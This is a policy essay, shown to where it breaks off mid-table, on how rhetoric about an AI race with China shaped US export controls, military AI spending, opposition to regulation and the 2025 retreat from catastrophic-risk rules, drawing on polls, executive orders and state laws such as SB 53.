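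*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how, between 2017 and 2025, American technology companies and their allies used the idea of an AI race with China to ask for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The Transformer article, which draws on the paper, accepts that some of these people sincerely believe in the race, but argues that the story misrepresents what the Chinese government wants from AI.

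The article relies mostly on public evidence, such as testimony to Congress, advertisements, submissions to the government and records of who funded whom. This is good evidence of who made the argument and what they wanted, but much weaker evidence of influence, because a company can mention China in every submission without persuading anyone. A collection of quotations about China also can't show how often the same companies cited jobs or medical research instead.

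Ó hÉigeartaigh also had a view beforehand. He has warned about the race narrative since 2017, and Rendall and colleagues quote his more recent conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation is concerned about catastrophic risk and also funded two of the think tanks the article describes as shaping American chip policy.

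### Companies that want lighter regulation

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. According to Transformer, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He added that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to win favour with the Chinese government.

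In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful AI models before their release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but he objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it is hard to say how much the China argument mattered.

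A year later the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

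The AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, says the race argument also appears in disputes over antitrust, data privacy and state support for industry, and has grown from "a sporadic talking point" into something closer to an official position. Politicians in both parties now use it without prompting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a Senate hearing where Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

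Opponents of regulation argue for lighter rules by presenting China sometimes as an example of too much regulation and sometimes as the country that wins if America regulates. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and identifies a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies advance the country's culture, values and interests. One witness, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against copying Chinese regulation, which he thought was too state-driven. Campaigns against state laws argue instead that regulation would let China get ahead.

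China has regulated AI for several years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes rules on recommendation algorithms from 2021, then restrictions on deepfakes, then a 2023 regulation on generative AI. The 2023 regulation was mainly meant to stop AI from producing content that the Communist Party forbids, so it offers little guidance on preventing catastrophes. Carnegie doesn't claim that the rules helped China catch up, but Chinese companies caught up considerably while they were in force, which is hard to reconcile with the view that regulation and competition can't go together.

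### Companies that sell to the military

In 2017, after the Chinese government published its AI plan, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, described the choice as "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His figure can't have included private investment, in which the United States was far ahead.

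The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and that Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. The Pentagon may have wanted these products even without the companies' lobbying. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper was already warning about China's ambitions and asking technology companies to work with the military.

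Race framing suits military AI better than most other subjects it is applied to, because armies do prepare to fight each other. It is less useful for deciding how much to buy or judging whether the products work.

### One race and two chip policies

Promoters of the AI race framing disagree about whether winning requires the United States to keep advanced chips from China or to sell them to China.

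In 2021, Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment and a five-fold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Several of the people behind the October 2022 export controls had studied or worked at the same few institutions. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford and worked at the commission. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern with misuse of AI in general became a concern with China in particular during these years.

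Dario Amodei of Anthropic has long argued for tighter controls, warning that if China built powerful AI first it "could surpass us economically and militarily". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed an alliance of countries that would develop AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. The alliance would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became more democratic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy. He soon started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy companies, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

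Members of Congress often argue for controls by pointing to theft. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports on an April 2026 House hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, opened it by calling chip smuggling "a pervasive threat facing law enforcement".

Nvidia uses the race to argue against the controls. It has called them "misguided" and said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, while he was President Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack" of chips, software and models. He thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* similarly argues that measures against China won't be enough, and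 that other countries will build on China's technology unless the United States spreads its own abroad.

Each side has a different race in mind, which helps explain these positions. Amodei and the Biden officials were worried about a race to invent AGI. If AGI is close and whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage, every chip that reaches a Chinese laboratory is a danger. Sacks and Nvidia were describing a race for adoption, which a country wins by having the most customers, so it makes little sense to refuse one. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Anyone who agrees with him has much less reason to support the controls.

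The two sides also disagree about what Chinese companies do when they can't buy American chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI in China, but Chinese companies responded by improving their software and building models that need less computing power. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls did at least as much to encourage Chinese innovation as to contain it. But a company can become more efficient and still be behind where it would have been with more chips. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress in written testimony in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power because of the controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion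 in 2026 alone.

Each position on chips also suits the commercial interests of the company that holds it. Nvidia makes money when it sells chips to China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that would like to buy them. The Trump administration's position is somewhere in between, as it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing either.

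Saying that America must beat China therefore barely predicts whether someone would sell it chips. Their position depends on other beliefs, about when AGI will arrive and how well China can replace American suppliers. Those beliefs are easier to test than the claim that there is a race, but they get less attention.

### OpenAI's requests in 2025

In early 2025 OpenAI responded to the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the response and found that every policy proposal mentioned it. OpenAI said Trump's policies could help American AI "prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Its requests included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data.

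OpenAI's request for data centres is fairly well justified even without the China argument. If customers want more AI than OpenAI can supply, that is a reason to build, and a local government can weigh it against the cost of electricity and water. Competition with China adds urgency, and perhaps a reason for officials to override local objections. But Chan's figures weaken the case for urgency, because American companies were already spending many times more than Chinese ones. He told Congress that if computing power decided everything, the United States "would hold the decisive advantage". OpenAI could fairly reply that the lead exists because of the spending, but that is a reason to keep spending and not obviously a reason to hurry.

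Whether a government agency should use AI hardly depends on a race. A tax office should probably buy a tool that helps it answer letters accurately, and shouldn't buy one that makes things up, regardless of what Chinese tax offices are doing. Military and intelligence agencies are different because they face an opponent.

The copyright request depends most on China. If Chinese companies can train on any book they like and American companies can't, the Americans are at a disadvantage. That justifies letting American companies use the books, but it doesn't justify letting them do so for free, because Congress could allow the training and make companies pay authors a fee. A company could make the same complaint about any law that costs it money and doesn't apply in China, including laws on wages and pollution.

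Only one of the three requests relies on a comparison with China, and that comparison doesn't settle who should pay. The other two might be good ideas anyway, and tying them to China mainly makes them harder to refuse. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes Washington in general this way: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

### What the promoters get right

An interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. Satellite photographs, not Thomas Lanphier's job at a missile company, proved that the missile gap was imaginary. Critics of the race also have interests and funders.

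Some evidence also suggests that promoters of the race framing believe it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios journalists who found that Biden's officials talked in public about misinformation and lost jobs, but were "unusually blunt in private" that staying ahead of China mattered most. If officials had used the race only to win public support, one would expect them to stress it more in public than in private. This evidence isn't conclusive, since officials who brief journalists in private are usually hoping to influence them.

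Some of the competition is also real and exists independently of lobbying. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises Washington's strategy of moving as fast as possible and denying China as many chips as it can, yet grants that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine". Both governments want secure chip supplies, they run cyber operations against each other, and their armed forces are adopting AI.

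The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, expects that American companies would obey an international agreement on AI because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. It compares this expected evasion to Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet behaviour under nuclear arms control. It argues that China, which is behind in both leading models and chips, would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up.

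This is a serious objection to an agreement that nobody can verify. It is weaker against a domestic law requiring safety tests, unless the tests take so long that American companies lose their lead. None of the campaign slogans above includes an estimate of how many weeks a test takes or how many weeks ahead the companies are.

The promoters' weakest claim is that the Chinese government is racing to AGI. Its most detailed national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The initiative aims to get AI into ordinary industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one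 place, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require.

On the public evidence, China looks much more like a country racing to adopt AI than one racing to invent AGI. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, and a government can change its mind without publishing a plan. Published strategies are imperfect evidence of secret intentions and may understate them, whereas in the missile gap the United States overestimated its rival. Promoters who cite the real competition over chips and weapons to justify policies that only make sense in a race to AGI are relying on listeners not to notice the difference between the two.

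### Whether the public wants to win

Polls give different impressions of American opinion depending on whether the question mentions a trade-off. When it doesn't, most Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest that America must win, and called the answer "a resounding yes". Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found milder support.

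When pollsters ask people to choose between leading in AI and being careful, most choose being careful. Vigers and Lall report this for Gallup in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Balara (2025) for Fox News in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and Swartz (2026) for the polling company Change Research in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the choice was between safety standards and no regulation at all.

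| Poll | Date and sample | Question, mostly in paraphrase | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | March–April 2025, 2,000 adults | How important is it "that the United States be the world leader in AI development and use"? (0 to 10) | 72% gave at least 6, and 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
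| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | 2025, national sample of adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows, or go as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Fox News (Balara) | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |
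| Change Research (Swartz) | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Do you prefer stricter rules, even if the US may lose its lead to China? | A majority preferred stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models, or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |

RAND's and Pew's results are closer than they look, because RAND's score of 6 out of 10 is barely above the middle and 77 per cent of Pew's respondents thought leadership was at least somewhat important. Pew also found large differences between groups. Leadership is extremely or very important to 54 per cent of Republicans but 34 per cent of Democrats, and to 56 per cent of people over 64 but 26 per cent of those under 30.

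The questions about trade-offs have flaws. "Careful" sounds better than "rapid" to most people, and the Fox question left out the disadvantages of being careful. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safeguards, described the standards in its question as preventing bioweapons and loss of human control. The alternative it offered was a policy that left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. It also used an opt-in panel, which is less reliable than a random sample.

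The polls' sponsors had different aims but got similar results, which makes it less likely that sponsorship explains the findings. Gallup ran its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Transformer lists among the organisations behind the Biden administration's competitive strategy, and found 80 per cent in favour of keeping the rules. A poll for a coalition of musicians, actors and writers found much the same. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that both guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology.

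Americans are also not very confident that their country is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. This probably isn't just the effect of DeepSeek. In GovAI's January 2019 survey report, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 52 per cent rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46 per cent said the same of American research. As after Sputnik, many Americans think their country is behind, but this hasn't made them want to win regardless of the consequences.

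RAND's survey is the best evidence that people can want American leadership in AI without wanting to drop the rules. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analyses the survey's other questions and reports that 78 per cent of respondents gave at least 6, on the same scale, to the importance of having someone monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Slightly fewer, 72 per cent, gave that score to American leadership. When asked whom they would trust most to manage such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above", but more than half of those who picked one of the listed options chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

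Sargent and his colleagues also found that people who were more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to trust the US government or private companies with advanced AI, but no more likely to say that oversight was unnecessary. If the race made people hostile to regulation, one would expect to see it among the most worried respondents.

Answers in other countries look similar. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,036 in China. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory systems with randomly varied features, and the researchers used these choices to infer which features people preferred. In the seven countries combined, people preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI, although race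 framing might suggest the opposite.

### Whether mentioning China changes the answer

None of these surveys shows how race framing affects opinion. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask half the respondents about AI regulation with a warning about China and ask the other half the same question without it. No published experiment seems to have done this. The AI Policy Institute asked about oversight in eight ways and found support between 59 and 78 per cent, but no two of the eight questions differ only in whether they mention China.

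The closest test of how the race framing affects public opinion is an experiment in the GovAI survey. Some respondents read a short article in which a national security official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking, and a control group read no article. All respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should spend more on military AI, and whether they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

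The message about staying ahead of China had little effect. Only the article that quoted Musk on the danger of war clearly changed opinions, and GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military spending by 27 per cent. People also saw less conflict between the two policies than one would expect from the debate in Washington, and on average they weakly supported both.

This result can't really show that race framing has little power over the public, because all the respondents, including the control group, were first told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of further framing. The questions also covered military spending and cooperation, not regulation, and the experiment took place years before ChatGPT.

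Separate polls offer weak evidence in the same direction. About 80 per cent chose caution both in Gallup's question, which didn't mention China, and in the Fox question, which did. But the samples and wording differ in too many other ways to rule out an effect from mentioning China.

Some of the industry's more specific requests are clearly unpopular. Only 16 per cent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted to bar states from regulating AI, and the Institute for Family Studies (2026) found strong opposition to the idea in both parties in three polls during 2025. Respondents give up nothing by stating a preference, though, and few voters may care enough about AI to change their vote, so a political committee with $100 million can still matter a good deal to a senator.

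People do raise the worry about China when they talk at more length. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), conservatives were more concerned than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. The National Institute for Public Policy makes a similar argument, but most of these men drew a different conclusion and supported a binding international agreement.

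## How rivalry displaces catastrophic risk on the policy agenda

In polls, most Americans preferred careful rules to speed, but in 2025 the federal government cancelled its main rule on catastrophic risk and then tried to stop the states from making their own. Britain and the European Union also turned towards growth and security, though not as far. Officials mostly justified these changes by citing competition, investment or free speech, and hardly any claimed that advanced AI had turned out to be safe. In this way, a problem can drop off the policy agenda because another replaces it, even though no one has solved it.

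### Five steps from risk to rivalry

Displacement begins with officials' limited attention. The 2023 Bletchley Park summit was about safety. France hosted a successor in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit, and added jobs, culture, the environment and investment to the programme. President Emmanuel Macron announced around €110 billion of investment pledges for French AI, according to the AI Now Institute. About a hundred experts had written a report on the risks of advanced AI for the summit, and it had to compete with these other topics and the pledges for officials' attention.

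Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. About 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement with much less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley declaration. The United States and Britain did not sign, and the British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

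Attention to rivalry doesn't always reduce attention to risk. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a 2023 speech in which Senator Chuck Schumer proposed safeguards for AI and also warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead. President Biden did much the same in his farewell address in January 2025. Covering both subjects is harder at a two-day summit or on a Senate calendar than in a speech. Nobody seems to have published a count of hearings, bills or speeches that compares mentions of China with mentions of safety, so it is hard to say how much attention has shifted from risk to rivalry.

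Politicians then describe a rule's burden on companies as an advantage for a rival. Sharing safety test results with the government, as Biden's order required, takes some staff time and means giving up some secrecy, and officials can weigh that against the value of knowing what a model can do. On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell sharply, Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that DeepSeek R1 showed how competitive the AI race would be. He said that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not.

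Sacks gave no estimate of how much Biden's order had delayed anyone, and he was wrong to suggest that only American companies had to wait for officials. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months in 2023 while Chinese regulators finished a security assessment. Those regulators cared mostly about political content, so Sacks was right that China had not copied the order.

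The word "security" then replaces "safety". On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The two words overlap a good deal, but "security" suggests an attacker, and some catastrophic risks, such as a company losing control of its own model, don't involve one.

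The British institute kept studying loss of control under its new name, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. The new name therefore changed less than critics feared. The name may still matter later, because a minister looking for savings could ask why a security institute studies accidents.

Race framing also helps move decisions to officials responsible for trade or defence. In December 2025 Trump told the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state AI laws, and told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. State legislators had been considering whether AI might harm their residents, but the commerce secretary had to assess whether their laws conflicted with a policy of American "global AI dominance".

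This step is less clear in model testing. Biden had placed the American safety institute in the Commerce Department and relied on the Defense Production Act, so trade and defence officials were already in charge when the risk framing was influential. The Trump administration gave them different instructions.

Finally, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a rule. Trump's *Executive Order 14179*, signed on 23 January 2025, required his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might be an obstacle to American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed, and offer every available exemption in the meantime. The order did not require anyone to find out what a measure was preventing. Supporters of a testing rule would therefore have to show that it did not hold American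 companies back, even if opponents had shown only that it might.

A rivalry doesn't have to shift the burden of proof. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and helped invent formal risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Under such a limit, the builder has to show that the plant meets it. Starr also thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate the risk and others should decide whether to accept it.

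No government has agreed such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies have instead set looser standards of their own and used the race with China to justify them. They also blame AI safety organisations, arguing that their warnings about extinction have helped speed up military adoption. Their account of the Cold War is a little too favourable, since a single American agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974. But American officials did consider reactor safety while the Soviet Union was also building reactors.

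### What governments dropped and kept

| Date in 2025 | Decision | Dropped or threatened on catastrophic risk | Kept or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Revocation of Biden's order | Developers' duty to report large training runs and share safety test results | Nothing |
| 23 January | Executive Order 14179 | Other measures taken under Biden's order, pending review | A promise of an action plan within 180 days |
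| 10–11 February | Paris summit | Safety as the main subject | The international scientific report on risks |
| 14 February | Renaming of the British institute | Little, apart from the word "safety" | Work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, plus a new team on crime |
| May–July | Proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | State rules on frontier models, if it had passed | State laws survived |
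| 3 June | Renaming of the US institute | The word "safety" | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, plus tests of foreign models |
| 23 July | AI Action Plan | Any return to compulsory reporting | Research on controlling AI, tests of frontier models, and screening of DNA orders |
| 11 December | Order against state AI laws | State rules on frontier models | A possible federal disclosure standard |

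*Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 of his other orders and memoranda, on subjects as varied as Covid vaccination for federal workers and sanctions over the West Bank. The stated reasons were diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". Agencies stopped work on Biden's AI policies at once, according to the head of a non-profit organisation quoted by Fortune (2025).

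Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which committed the government to sustaining "America's global AI dominance" and to AI systems free from "ideological bias". He mentioned neither China nor catastrophic risk in the order. The head of the non-profit called it a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy.

On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But the centre kept its voluntary agreements to test developers' models, and its priorities included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist other governments' regulation of American companies, two jobs that fit a race framing better. In September the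 centre reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier than American ones to manipulate into following malicious instructions. This was useful safety research that the government could also present as an American advantage over China.

July's AI Action Plan has over 90 policy actions by the law firm Paul Hastings' count, grouped under innovation, infrastructure and international affairs. At the launch, Trump promised "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". TIME reported that under the plan, agencies were to find and remove rules that needlessly hinder AI, and states with burdensome laws could face limits on AI funding.

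The plan also kept a fair amount of work on catastrophic risk. It called for the renamed centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for federally funded laboratories to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It also proposed new research on understanding and controlling AI systems. People who fear losing control of AI would want the same research, but the plan justified it mainly on the grounds that nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes it hard to use AI in defence and other fields where lives depend on it.

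The federal government dropped the duties it had placed on companies but kept much of the research and testing. This is a considerable loss, because a voluntary system depends on the cooperation of the companies it tests. Catastrophic risk still remained part of federal policy, especially where officials could describe it as a national security problem.

The administration and its allies also tried to override state laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In December Trump issued an order without Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), opens with Trump's declaration that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that its companies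 must be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

Trump promised in the December order that his proposal for a federal law would leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI. He did not list laws on catastrophic risk, although he left room to add other subjects. He also asked the commerce secretary to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the constitutional right to free speech. This could threaten safety laws, because they often require companies to publish their plans and report accidents. A strong national disclosure standard would be better than a patchwork for most purposes, but Trump only asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider one that would replace conflicting state standards.

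### Whether rivalry caused the change

Trump repealed Biden's order a week before the alarm over R1, so the alarm could not have caused the repeal. He had been promising it for more than a year. He began hinting at it soon after Biden signed the order in October 2023, according to Fortune (2024). At a rally in Iowa that December, he said he would cancel the order "on Day One" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party put the promise in its platform in July 2024. In the platform's two sentences on AI, the party complained that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Those sentences don't mention China, although the platform's chapter on trade discusses it at length.

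Opponents of Biden's AI order were already citing rivalry with China before DeepSeek became widely known. In 2024 the Washington Examiner reported that critics thought the order put American dominance over China at risk. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) presented the repeal mainly as a promise kept, but added that Biden's requirements would "threaten American technological leadership". Race framing therefore helped to justify the repeal, along with objections to regulation and to what Republicans saw as political bias in AI.

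The election explains the repeal of Biden's order much better than R1 does. If Kamala Harris had won, DeepSeek would still have released the same model on the same day, but the order would probably have survived. She had announced the American safety institute herself in 2023. Trump would probably have revoked the order even if China had had no AI industry, because he objected to it for other reasons.

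Industry pressure is a more plausible cause of the attempts to override state laws. In March 2025 Google asked for federal law to take precedence over state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI complained of a patchwork that could undermine American leadership. Google also wrote that policymakers had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", which comes close to openly asking them to move risk down the agenda. The House passed its moratorium two months later. This timing doesn't prove influence, but several officials already agreed with the companies. Fortune noted in 2024 that Vance's views on AI came partly from his ties with Silicon Valley figures who opposed regulation, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI.

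The companies did not ask only for fewer rules. Anthropic, for instance, asked the government to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly, but also to build up its own ability to assess any powerful AI system, which is roughly what the renamed American centre does.

The change also began before Trump returned to office. The AI Now Institute argues that Biden's administration had already combined economic and security goals in its AI policy, through chip controls, plans for data centres and a national security memorandum in October 2024. On this account, Trump kept Biden's support for the industry and dropped the conditions attached to it. This seems broadly right, and it means that race framing and risk framing coexisted in the same documents for a couple of years, so officials who opposed the safety rules could drop them and keep the rest.

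The December order has the clearest race language of all these measures, but Trump also gave three reasons for it that have nothing to do with China. He argued that 50 sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, that some states force companies to build political bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. He was blunter in a remark quoted in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), saying that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Race framing made the matter sound urgent, but the argument against a patchwork of state laws does not depend on having a rival.

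In Europe the main worry was growth. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and had too much regulation. In February 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed law on AI liability and announced a €20 billion programme for very large computing centres. In April it asked how it could make its AI Act less burdensome for small companies, and in November it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job. Europe was competing as much with American companies as with Chinese ones, and few people described the competition as a matter of survival.

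Yet Europe's rules on catastrophic risk became stricter in 2025. The AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable models took effect in August, and the accompanying code of practice covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission was worried about growth and relaxed the rules on ordinary business uses, which affect many more companies, but mostly left the rules for the most capable models alone.

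The British government was also looking for growth, and it postponed a planned AI bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* attributes the delay to a fear that prescriptive rules would scare off investors. Britain may have wanted to stay on good terms with Washington too. If so, the American change influenced British policy indirectly, whether or not British ministers believed in a race.

### American states that legislated anyway

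On 29 September 2025, two months after the AI Action Plan, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control. Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

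New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, just over a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The act has similar requirements, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, creates an office to oversee developers, and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law, SB 315.

These laws suggest that race framing does not reliably remove catastrophic risk from the agenda. They passed even though their opponents had ample money and the president's support, and used the China argument throughout. This is partly because the United States has many policy agendas. State legislators don't sit on intelligence committees or negotiate with Beijing, and their voters mostly want safety rules. The Senate's 99 votes against the moratorium suggest that even national politicians found it hard to tell their states not to act. Many senators had other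 reasons for their vote, such as protecting children or the music industry, so it was hardly a victory for concern about catastrophic risk.

The race framing may have made the laws milder, but its influence is difficult to separate from ordinary bargaining. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required testing and made it easier for the state to sue. SB 53 lets each company write its own plan and penalizes it for ignoring the plan or lying about it. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. But politicians commonly weaken bills to get them passed, and Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was not about China. An expert group he appointed after the veto recommended transparency as a starting point.

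A court or Congress could still override these state laws. A president can't cancel them by executive order alone, but can use an order to threaten a state's federal funding. In the December order, Trump made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allows. He also asked agencies to consider withholding other grants unless states agreed not to enforce such laws.

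### China's cycle of control and growth

Chinese policy is a useful comparison because it has changed direction several times without a change of government. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods and find that the leadership loosens its control of AI when it thinks the country is behind, and tightens control when it feels strong.

| Period | Leaders' view of China's AI | Economy | Rules on AI |
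|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of around 6.5% | Few |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, perhaps ahead in some areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021, after the first lockdowns | Strict rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
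| Since early 2025 | Confident, after R1 | Weak | Mixed |

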